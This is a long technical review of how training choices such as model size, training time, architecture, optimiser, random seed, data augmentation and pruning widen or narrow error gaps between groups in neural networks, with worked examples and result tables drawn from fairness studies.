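Counting faces would not have revealed this problem. Bell and Sagun tested whether a simple property of the data, the distance between the average images of two classes, predicts how well a network separates them. It explained about 6% of the variation.

Medical images can have the same problem. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studied models that outline tumours in scans. The models did less well on younger patients, whose tumours were 66% larger on average and more varied. Training on 349 patients from each age group had no meaningful effect on the gap. Training on labels that already contained an age bias widened it. A comparison of shared and separate models could fail to reveal this effect if both learned from the same labels.

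### Model size, data and training time

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, returned to the first definition. They divided photographs into two classes and turned some of them into negatives, so the two groups were negatives and normal photographs. In a typical version, 80% of the pictures in one class were negatives, compared with 20% in the other. They measured how much more often each group's more common class appeared in the model's predictions than in the true labels.

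Small networks amplified the link a great deal, medium ones least, and the largest somewhat more than medium ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on whether the picture is a negative because that is easy to detect. A very large network can recognise both the object and the negative, and may use the negative to become more confident. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding pictures reduced amplification. Amplification was also low for very small training sets, probably because those networks never learned the link properly.

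Amplification also varied over the 500 passes through the data. It was strongest near the start, fell as accuracy improved, and rose slightly at the end. When the roles were swapped, so that the network had to recognise negatives and the objects defined the groups, the early predictions showed a weaker link between the two than the data did.

A third experiment used images that blended a picture that determined the class with one that determined the group. The network weakened the link between group and class when the class picture was clearer, and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer. Amplification in these experiments therefore depended on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. Engineers seldom control this in real applications, and measuring it may require training a model to predict people's sex or race. The experiments covered only image tasks with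 two classes and two groups.

### A theory of shared models

Subramonian and colleagues worked out when a shared model should amplify an error gap. They used ridge regression, which predicts an outcome $y$ as a weighted sum of inputs $x$ and penalises large weights:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - x_i^\top w\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. Each group has its own true weights, spread of inputs and amount of label noise. The model adjusts only $m$ numbers, which a fixed random matrix turns into the weights $w$, so changing $m$ changes the model's size. This setup imitates a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear function.

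A simpler invented example shows why balanced groups aren't enough. There is one input, which averages zero in both groups. Its variance is 2 in group A and 1 in group B. The outcome is exactly 1 times the input in A and 4 times the input in B. With unlimited data and no penalty, separate models make no errors. A shared model has to choose one slope $w$, and with equal groups it minimises

$$2\,(w-1)^2 + (w-4)^2$$

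The best choice is $w = 2$, which gives a mean squared error of 2 in group A and 4 in group B. The groups are the same size and have the same average outcome, so the error gap doesn't come from a shortcut. It arises because the shared model cannot fit both groups' rules and stays closer to the rule of the group whose inputs vary more.

Sharing one model between groups can also narrow a gap. When both groups follow the same rule but one has noisier labels, a separate model for the noisy group learns badly, while a shared model benefits from the other group's cleaner labels. Subramonian and colleagues confirmed this with a deep network and handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, mislabelling 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. As training continued, the separate networks developed a clear gap, but the shared network's gap stayed small.

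Model size has a less obvious effect. In these linear models, error peaks when the number of adjustable parameters is about equal to the number of training examples, because the model can then only just fit them all. With 1,000 examples split evenly between two groups, the separate models reach this peak at 500 parameters each and the shared model at 1,000. If there are also more input features than examples, ADD falls below 1 near 500 parameters, because the separate models' error peaks there, and is highest near 1,000. Beyond that, it levels off above 1, so enlarging the model further does not remove the amplification.

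To cover training time, the theory uses an existing approximation in which stopping after time $t$ is like using a penalty of $\lambda = 1/t$. With a strong penalty or very short training, ADD is close to 1. As training continues, ADD rises above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and falls below 1 in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and examples are similar, ADD first falls and then rises. There may therefore be a best stopping time. But an ADD of 1 after very short training doesn't indicate a good model, because a model that has learned almost nothing performs about equally badly whether or not the groups share it.

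The theory carries over only partly to deep networks. The direction of the effect held in the digit experiment, but the prediction about short training did not match ResNet-18, whose amplification factor was highest early on. Hall and colleagues also found an early peak, but in the other kind of amplification. The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear networks may amplify bias in other ways. The theory proves that amplification is possible without imbalance or shortcuts, but an engineer could not use it to choose the size or stopping time of a real network.

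### The favoured group can change

The group that a model favours early in training may not be the one it favours at the end. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, derived this for a linear classifier that learns from one example at a time. In the simplest case, the groups have nearly the same rule and the same average input. The group with the larger spread of inputs then improves faster at first, whatever its size. With small training steps, the group that does better in the end is the one with the larger product

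$$\text{share of the data} \times \text{standard deviation of the inputs}$$

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the data and has a standard deviation of 1, while group B makes up 20% and has a standard deviation of 3. Group B will lead at first, but A will overtake it, because 0.8 × 1 is greater than 0.2 × 3. If the labels are also unbalanced within the groups, the classifier learns a shortcut in an even earlier phase, and the lead can change twice.

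Jain and colleagues saw both patterns in small neural networks that had to detect whether handwritten digits were rotated. In a similar test on photographs, changing a group's share of the data made almost no difference until late in training. So an engineer who measures the gap only once, partway through training, may identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. Some methods that infer the small groups from a model's early mistakes could fail for the same reason.

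In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that when the minority contributes little to the loss, the solution for the full dataset lies very close to a "stereotypical" solution that ignores the minority. Training can reach the stereotypical solution first and then move slowly towards the other, because the gradient there is tiny. In one test with ResNet-18, the two solutions differed by 0.6% of the size of the weights, but getting from one to the other took 469 passes through the data.

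They also trained networks on ten classes of photographs, nine with 5,000 pictures each and one with only 50. ResNet-18 needed 292% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the small class than to reach 90% overall. If it reached 90% overall after 20 passes through the data, it would need about 58 more for the small class. The extra training was 450% for a network with about half a million parameters and 145% for one with 42 million. For high-earning women, who made up 3% of a set of census records, the extra training was 416%. These figures mostly describe accuracy on the training data, where a network can also reach high accuracy by memorising the rare examples.

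### Do larger models hurt minorities?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, gave small groups extra weight in the loss and varied the width of a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new pictures. Worst-group error rose above 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training picture, even though average error fell. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fit the training data perfectly.

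Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require less memorising. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training pictures do not fit the shortcut, and the real features are so noisy that a model relying on them would misclassify 600. A large model would have to memorise 300 pictures if it used the shortcut and 600 if it used the real features, so training favours the shortcut. A small model cannot memorise the 300 pictures, and their extra weight means that getting them wrong adds a lot to the training loss, so it has to use the real features.

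In simulations, increasing a model's size hurt performance on the worst group more when the majority was larger and the shortcut clearer. When the groups were equal in size, large models did best on the worst group. This fits Bell and Sagun's finding that widening a network reduced amplification on balanced data.

The result has further limits. Sagawa and colleagues noted that without the extra weights, worst-group error was poor at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under standard training, larger models generally did not harm worst-group performance, and larger pretrained models often improved it. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable method of balancing the classes, larger models raised worst-group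 accuracy by up to 12 points where they could fit all the training data, and by up to 40 where they could not. With an unsuitable method or none, larger models made little difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it.

Larger networks do not reliably reduce bias either. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared networks of 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. The larger ones were slightly more accurate overall, but neither worst-group performance nor the fairness measures improved consistently.

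### Tuning, stopping time and separate models

Hall and colleagues suggest choosing a network's size, regularisation and training schedule partly by how much they amplify bias. This lowers accuracy somewhat. In their experiments, the best weight decay for accuracy was 0.00019, and the best for low amplification was 0.00052. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off between shortcut use and test error for linear models, so engineers who tune only for average accuracy may choose models that rely on the shortcut. Tuning for low amplification also requires group labels, and the right setting varies. Weight decay had almost no effect on the gaps that Bell and Sagun measured.

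It is just as hard to decide in advance how long to train. Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks, so that the minority can catch up. But when LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by repeating or reweighting examples, long training made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. The models had probably overfitted the few examples used most often in training. Stopping early at a well-chosen point seemed to prevent the collapse. Engineers therefore need to track each group's error on held-out data throughout training, which takes more computing and enough held-out examples from the smallest group.

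Separate models avoid the compromise between two rules. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) shows that, for linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, the best shared classifier can in the worst case have a loss at least 1/4 higher than the best separate ones, even if it is given each person's group. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) instead measures the benefit of separate classifiers for a particular population, compared with a classifier that is not given the group. Both papers compare the best possible classifiers, whereas in practice each separate model is trained on fewer examples.

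That cost is visible in *Handling Incomplete Multimodal Data in ASD Diagnosis*, a study of autism diagnosis with 1,812 male and 401 female subjects:

| Design | AUC, male | AUC, female | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.854 | 0.821 | 0.033 |
| Shared model | 0.871 | 0.832 | 0.039 |
| Shared model, separate final parts | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.033 |

Using the gap in AUC instead of the gap in error gives an ADD of 0.039/0.033, or about 1.2. The shared model amplifies the gap but performs better for both sexes than separate models do. Sharing most of the network and separating only the final part gave the best results for both sexes, with no amplification.

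Separate models can work when there is enough data. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* found that training on one sex alone did not help in its smaller dataset. In the larger one, it helped both sexes, and accuracy for women rose from 85.5% to 90.7%.

Whether separate models for women and men improve prediction can depend on the measure. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports results for five splits of its data. On average, separate models raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.87 for women and from 0.72 to 0.82 for men. Accuracy barely changed for men, and for women it fell from 85.6% to 81.9%.

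Using separate models also requires knowing each person's group for every prediction, and small groups are most at risk if anything else makes learning harder. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), modelling each group separately generally made the quality of artificial records more equal across groups. Under strong privacy protection, however, the records became less useful overall, and the minority's records were affected most.

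## Do architecture, optimiser and random seed change which group gets the errors?

Training starts from random weights, and a network's design affects how evenly it divides images between classes before it has seen any data. In *Initial Guessing Bias* (2024), Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi passed photographs of cats and dogs through many untrained two-layer networks. Most networks of one design split the photographs roughly in half, while most networks of another design classified nearly all of them as dogs or nearly all of them as cats.

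### Why an untrained network prefers one class

The second design uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so their average output is above zero. The next layer multiplies these averages by random weights, which gives each class score an offset that is the same for every photograph. If the offsets of two classes differ by much more than the scores vary between photographs, the class with the larger offset scores higher almost every time.

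Francazi and colleagues measure the strength of this preference with a ratio of variances:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{weights}}(\mu_c)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{data}}(O_c)}$$

Here $O_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $\mu_c$ is its average over the dataset. The numerator measures how much that average varies across sets of random weights, and the denominator measures how much the score varies across photographs when the weights are fixed.

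In very wide networks both quantities follow bell curves. The share of photographs that a network puts in the first of two classes is then $\Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}\,Z)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal number drawn once for each network and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\gamma = 0$, every network splits the data evenly. For a single layer of ReLU units and inputs centred on zero,

$$\gamma = \frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)} = \frac{1}{\pi - 1} \approx 0.47$$

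and about a third of untrained networks put more than three quarters of the photographs in one class. If $\gamma = 100$, about four in five networks put at least 99% in one class.

Several common design choices increase $\gamma$. Max pooling does so because it keeps only the largest of several values, which pushes the averages further from zero. Scaling pixels to between 0 and 1 instead of centring them on zero also increases $\gamma$. Extra layers strengthen an existing preference but cannot create one. Tanh units, whose outputs are symmetric around zero, cause no preference if the inputs are centred. Adding a suitable offset to ReLU units greatly reduces the preference.

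The team found the same preference in standard image networks, including ResNets and vision transformers. It also appeared when they attached new, untrained final layers to a pretrained network, as engineers often do to adapt a model to a new task.

### Where the normalisation goes

Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, extended the theory to normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network to keep training stable. Batch normalisation adjusts each unit using its average and spread across a batch of examples. Layer normalisation uses the average and spread across all the units in a layer, for one example at a time. Engineers can put either kind before or after the ReLU units:

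| Normalisation | Preference with one hidden layer | Preference with many layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | Strong |
| Batch, before ReLU | Weak | Weak |
| Layer, before ReLU | Weak | Strong |
| Either kind, after ReLU | Almost none | Almost none |

Batch normalisation before the ReLU units recentres each unit, which stops the offsets from building up across layers. Layer normalisation in the same position does not stop this build-up. It subtracts the average across the layer, but the offsets of different units cancel out in that average, so each unit keeps its offset.

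### How long the preference lasts

If the two classes are equally common and a network puts 95% of the examples in one of them, its accuracy can be at most 55%. It therefore has to lose this preference to learn. In tests on classifying cats and dogs, stronger preferences took longer to disappear. With imbalanced data, a preference might help if it favours the rare class.

Francazi and colleagues also trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on ten classes of photographs. When they put batch normalisation after the ReLU units instead of before them, as is usual, the network lost its initial preference for one class sooner and its accuracy rose faster. Test accuracy still differed between the two designs after their training curves had merged. An engineer who compares designs after only a few epochs may pick one that does well mainly on the class it preferred at the start.

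The loss function affects this early phase too. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, tested two losses designed to tolerate wrong labels and found that they can fail to guide training when the initial preference is present. In language models, a trace of the starting weights can last much longer. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained models prefer certain words or word fragments, depending on the seed, and that the last hidden layer remains weakly correlated with these preferences during training.

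### From classes to groups

These experiments concern classes, not groups of people, but a preference for one class can still cause a gap between groups if their base rates differ. In the hospital where 40% of the men and 10% of the women are ill, a network that calls everyone healthy makes more errors on men (40% against 10%), while one that calls everyone ill makes more errors on women (90% against 60%). The random starting weights determine which class the network prefers, so this mechanism cannot easily explain a gap that affects the same group every time engineers retrain the model.

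Face recognition offers more direct evidence. *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that untrained face recognition networks already have gaps between groups similar to those of trained ones, and infers that the bias is built into the architectures. Imbalanced training data cannot have caused the gaps in untrained networks, but the photographs used to test them could have. If the pictures of one group vary more in pose, lighting or hairstyle, even random features will match them less reliably.

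### 355 face recognition runs

Dooley and colleagues then tested how much the design matters after training. They used gender-balanced subsets of two face datasets, CelebA (more than 200,000 photographs of 10,177 people) and VGGFace2 (more than 3.1 million photographs of 9,131 people). They trained 29 architectures, each 9 to 13 times with different loss functions, optimisers and learning rates, for a total of 355 runs.

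The task was to match a photograph with another one of the same person. Each network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and it makes an error if the closest other photograph shows someone else. The rank of a photograph is the number of pictures of other people that are closer to it than the correct match, so a rank of 0 means success. The main fairness measure was rank disparity:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n_{\text{men}}}\sum_{x \in \text{men}} \mathrm{rank}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{women}}}\sum_{x \in \text{women}} \mathrm{rank}(x)\right|$$

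The disparity is 2 whether the average rank is 1 for men and 3 for women or the other way round. The measure can therefore show that a design changes the size of the gap, but not that it changes which gender gets more of the errors.

Among runs with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. Choosing the most accurate model therefore does not reliably give a small disparity, although the most accurate models on VGGFace2 did have small disparities. Chance differences between training runs would also weaken the correlation, and the team repeated only the best-performing combinations, using three seeds for each.

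### Searching for a fairer architecture

The Dual Path Network (DPN) had the lowest error on both collections, so Dooley and colleagues used it as the starting point for an automatic search. Each of three operations in its repeating block could take nine forms, giving 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 architectures. The search also chose the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. To find designs with both low error and low rank disparity, it trained many candidates briefly and continued training the promising ones.

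They also combined the models with existing remedies. One of these randomly changes some training labels in the group that the model serves better:

| Training data | Model | Error | Rank disparity | Rank disparity after changing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| VGGFace2 | Search result 301 | 3.66% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | ArcFace baseline | 11.30% | 4.60 | 2.70 |
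| CelebA | Search result 000 | 3.25% | 2.18 | 0.03 |
| CelebA | Search result 010 | 4.14% | 2.27 | 5.46 |
| CelebA | Search result 680 | 3.22% | 1.96 | 4.50 |

On VGGFace2, the team applied three remedies to three existing architectures, and none of the resulting networks had a disparity below 0.25. The network from the search had a disparity of 0.23 with no remedy. It also did better on photographs from other collections, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, where it was 96.6% accurate, compared with 93.0% for the best DPN. The team reports that the new networks also had smaller gaps by race and age, although the search had considered only gender.

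To find out why, they trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from each network's last layer. It was right 70% of the time for the new network and 86% to 91% of the time for three versions of DPN. The new network therefore seems to use less information about gender to identify people, though the test does not prove that this caused the smaller gap.

The most striking number in the table, the disparity of 0.03, may be partly due to luck, because changing the labels almost eliminated the gap for one architecture but more than doubled it for the two others from the same search.

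### Are architectures inherently biased?

When Dooley and colleagues changed the model's design but kept the data the same, the gap in errors between groups changed. Their experiment therefore shows that the data alone cannot determine the size of the gap, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves".

The results suggest, though, that the bias isn't inherent to an architecture, since an inherent bias should stay much the same when engineers change the data or the training settings. The architectures with the best combinations of error and disparity differed between the two collections, and the best settings differed between architectures. One architecture did best with the ArcFace loss and either of two optimisers, while another did best with two different losses and only one of those optimisers. Some architectures, such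 as VoVNet and DenseNet, gave very different results when only the seed changed.

A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still have worse or more difficult photographs of one group. The error gap could start with these differences, and the architecture could determine how much of it remains. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to match the photographs for quality and difficulty and retrain every architecture with many seeds.

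Better accuracy explains part of the improvement too. On CelebA, the best search result cut the ArcFace baseline's error rate by 72% but its rank disparity by only 57%. Elsewhere the paper gives the baseline's error as 4.35% instead of 11.30%, which would make the gain in accuracy much smaller. In a comparison of three search methods, the chosen network had the highest accuracy and the lowest rank disparity, but it scored worst on a measure based on the ratio of the groups' errors.

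*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* reports that the choice of optimiser affected both accuracy and fairness more than model size or batch size did.

### How optimisers treat rare examples

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp, Adam and its variant AdamW first divide each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

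Suppose one weight matters only for common examples and has a gradient of 0.99, while another matters only for rare ones and has a gradient of 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, SGD moves the first weight by 0.099 and the second by 0.001. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, moves both by 0.1.

This helps the rare examples only if they depend on weights that the majority doesn't use. Suppose both groups depend on the same weight, and the majority contributes 0.99 to the weight's gradient while the minority contributes −0.01. The total is 0.98, so both optimisers move the weight in the direction that lowers the majority's loss.

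Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, calculated how long the majority can dominate training. Let $\psi$ be the strength of the minority's influence on the loss, which is roughly proportional to its share of the data. As long as the total gradient is large compared with $\psi$, every step lowers the majority's loss, whoever the minority is. In gradient descent the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. During this phase that rate is at least $\psi^2 D^2$, where $D$ is a constant, so the phase can last at most

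$$t_{\text{gradient}} \leq \frac{L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{min}}}{\psi^2 D^2}$$

In sign descent the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute gradients. If $s$ weights have gradients other than zero throughout, the limit becomes

$$t_{\text{sign}} \leq \frac{L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{min}}}{\psi D \sqrt{s}}$$

Making the minority's influence ten times weaker therefore raises the first limit 100-fold and the second only tenfold.

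These are upper limits, and Lezane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them does not prove that sign descent always leaves the phase earlier. The end of the phase means only that some possible minority could start to gain at the majority's expense, and that minority need not be the group anyone is worried about. When the team measured the times in linear regression, the advantage of sign descent grew in proportion to $1/\psi^{0.90}$ on one dataset, close to the $1/\psi$ that the limits suggest, but only in proportion to $1/\psi^{0.37}$ on another.

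### Do adaptive optimisers narrow the gap?

Lezane and colleagues also compared practical optimisers, including Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of weights so that no direction dominates the step. In the first task below, the rare examples were plots of aspen forest, which made up 1.6% of the data and were grouped into a larger class. In the second, they were photographs of cars, most of which the team had removed from the training set.

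| Task | Optimiser | Accuracy, rare examples | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type | SGD | 51.4% | 88.3% |
| Forest type | AdamW | 63.9% | 91.0% |
| Photographs | SGD | 86.0% | 92.9% |
| Photographs | AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| Photographs | Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% |

The figures for photographs are averages over the first 30 iterations. After 40 iterations, accuracy had reached 99% on both the cars and the other photographs, so the advantage there was speed. In a small language model, the loss on the rarest 5% of words and word fragments kept rising under SGD, but under AdamW and Muon it rose at first and then fell.

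The best optimiser also depends on the degree of imbalance. *Softsign* (2026) compared optimisers on two classes of photographs, with class ratios from 1:1 to 200:1 and 40 runs for each result. SGD was the best or about level with the best up to 5:1, but its performance dropped quickly from 10:1. Signum, a form of sign descent, did best from 100:1 upwards. In between, a method that moves gradually from one kind of step to the other did best.

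The choice of optimiser may also affect how much a network relies on shortcuts. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved for a simplified task that gradient descent learns a straight boundary between two classes, while sign descent learns a bent one that is closer to the best possible. They then added a coloured patch to handwritten digits, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, and swapped the colours in the test images. A network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 86% for one trained with Adam.

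On the four benchmarks that researchers often use to study balancing, the results were mixed. These are worst-group accuracies, with the variation across four runs:

| Benchmark | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 71.95 ± 0.94% | 73.44 ± 2.57% |
| CelebA (images) | 67.64 ± 3.09% | 68.19 ± 2.66% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 54.38 ± 1.59% | 67.21 ± 1.93% |
| CivilComments (text) | 43.72 ± 4.22% | 69.64 ± 2.18% |

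The differences between Adam and SGD on images are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences on text are large, but average accuracy on CivilComments also rose, from 73.0% to 83.7%, so part of the gain probably comes from better training overall. Vasudeva and colleagues also tried several learning rates for Adam but only one per benchmark for SGD, which may have favoured Adam.

In *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, Kolahdouzi, Gunes and Etemad (2025) compared how SGD and adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp affect group fairness. In a simplified model, RMSProp was more likely than SGD to settle on a fair solution, especially when the imbalance was severe. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adaptive scaling makes the updates from two groups more similar in size. The largest possible increase in the demographic parity gap in a single step is no greater with an adaptive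 optimiser than with SGD, but this does not determine the gap after thousands of steps.

Adaptive optimisers have not consistently done better than SGD in tests on real groups. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, models trained on CelebA with SGD tended to be more accurate and have smaller gaps between groups than those trained with Adam, an adaptive optimiser. On Fitz17k, a collection of skin disease photographs, Adam gave better overall performance with competitive fairness. Engineers therefore have to compare optimisers on their own data, after tuning the learning rate for each one.

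### One training run is not enough

Even with the same data, architecture and optimiser, two training runs can produce different gaps between groups. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that the order of the examples has the dominant effect on fairness. The model's predictions are less certain for people from underrepresented groups, so a small change in the weights can reverse many of those predictions. The last few batches before training stops can therefore change the gap noticeably.

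The team used this effect to improve group accuracy by controlling which examples the model sees last. They also proposed a way to estimate the variation that takes much less computation than training the model many times. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they write that retraining with a different seed can lead to "dramatic changes" in measured bias.

Comparing single training runs can make one of two equally fair methods look fairer. Suppose, for illustration, that each method's group gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between the two gaps then has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ points, and one method will appear at least 3 points fairer in about 29% of comparisons. Averaging ten runs of each method reduces the standard deviation to 0.9 points, and a difference of at least 3 points would then appear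 less than once in a thousand comparisons.

When researchers choose the fairest of many training runs, its small gap in errors between groups is probably due in part to luck. They can check this by retraining the same design with new seeds, and by testing the chosen model on people whose data they did not use to choose it.

Averaging over seeds is the right way to judge a method, but a hospital installs only one of the models. If half of the models are worse for women and half for men, the average gap may be zero, but patients still face the installed model's gap. The hospital therefore also needs to measure that model's errors.

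## Why do augmentation, compression and privacy protection cost some groups more than others?

Engineers alter training pictures to raise accuracy, shrink networks to fit on a phone, and add noise during training to protect the privacy of the people in the data. They usually judge these changes by average accuracy, which can hide a large drop for a small group.

### Crops that make a label wrong

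Data augmentation means training on altered copies of pictures, each with its original label. In random cropping, the network trains on a random part of each picture, enlarged to full size. The standard setting allows crops as small as 8% of the picture.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022) shows that the choice of data augmentation affects some classes far more than others. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained the image network ResNet-50 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with 20 runs for each setting. Smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered it from 68% to 46% on the class "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

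Cropping an image does no harm as long as its label remains true. When the team showed crops to six trained networks, 8% of the picture was enough to recognise some classes, while for others accuracy began to fall once about half the picture was missing. A small patch of a zebra still has stripes, but a small patch of an academic gown may be plain black cloth. Colour changes can have the same effect. A car is recognisable in any colour, but a green lemon looks like a lime. Training still uses the original label, so the network learns a wrong rule.

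Weight decay and dropout also helped some classes and hurt others, although neither alters the images, so wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation. Balestriero and colleagues suggest that each class has its own best setting, while engineers choose one for all of them. Average accuracy was 77.1% with standard cropping and would have been 79.4% if each class had its best setting. The 79.4% figure is somewhat too high because it is based on the best of several noisy results for each class.

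The damage can also carry over to a new task. When the team reused the networks to identify plants and animals, accuracy on one species was 30% for networks originally trained with cropping, compared with 70% for those trained without it.

### Cars, wheels and better labels

Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping images from the classes that suffer, but accuracy on those classes fell just as fast. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, and the network learns to label it "car". It then labels pictures of wheels "car" too, so accuracy on "wheel" falls even if engineers never crop a wheel. The remedy is to crop the cars less severely.

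The same team found that the original study had overstated the losses. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if it shows both an academic gown and a mortarboard, and it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When the team accepted any label human annotators had judged correct, the average loss for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. By this measure, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping. Other errors were real, such as mistaking bath towels for pillows.

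To reduce these errors, Kirichenko and colleagues looked for classes that the network predicted wrongly more often as the crops got smaller, as it did with "car". They then used milder cropping for 50 of those classes:

| Cropping during training | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, down to 8% of the picture | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild, down to 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% |
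| None for the classes that suffer | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder for the 50 classes predicted too often | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The label-aware method recovered almost half of the loss and barely changed the average. But these figures use the original single labels, so some of the gain may come from choosing between two correct labels.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extended the question to methods that blend images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tested a remedy on five datasets and found that it reduced the differences in accuracy between classes that augmentation adds. All of this work concerns classes rather than groups of people. It would matter for a group if, for example, cropping made a disease that mainly affects that group look like a more common one.

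### What pruning removes

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. Both save memory and can make a model faster.

An invented example shows why pruning a network's weights reduces accuracy on rare cases first. A test set has 990 ordinary photographs and 10 unusual ones. Removing one weight would make the network misclassify 1% of the ordinary photographs, or about 10. Removing another would make it misclassify half of the unusual ones, or 5. The second removal lowers average accuracy less. Pruning also removes small weights first, and weights that matter only for unusual examples may stay small because few examples push them away from zero.

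Quantisation rounds the weights. Like the small differences in weights between training runs, rounding mostly reverses predictions that were already uncertain.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks on ImageNet for each level of pruning. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average:

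| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 76.5% | 119 |

About 50 classes would pass this test by chance, so 30% pruning and 16-bit weights affected the classes fairly evenly. Some classes did better than average after pruning, but the losses were larger than the gains.

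Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, and this is true when the two save similar amounts of memory. Pruning 70% of the weights affected three times as many classes as going from 32 bits to 8, which saves three quarters of the memory. But at the same average accuracy of 76.5%, pruning affected fewer classes than 8-bit quantisation.

Many of the pictures that pruning affected were hard even for unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, the networks' most common answer changed for about a tenth of the test pictures, and unpruned networks were 40% accurate on these. People who inspected a sample judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected pictures, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the apparent loss in accuracy therefore comes from poor labels, as it does with cropping.

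### Pruning and groups of people

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with groups of people. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are much rarer than blond women. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate for blond hair rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

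These are relative increases. In absolute terms, the rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.38% for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed slightly. The result for age is stronger evidence that pruning can widen a gap. The overall error rate rose from 5.2% to 6.2% for younger people and from 5.7% to 7.8% for older people, so the gap widened in both absolute and relative terms.

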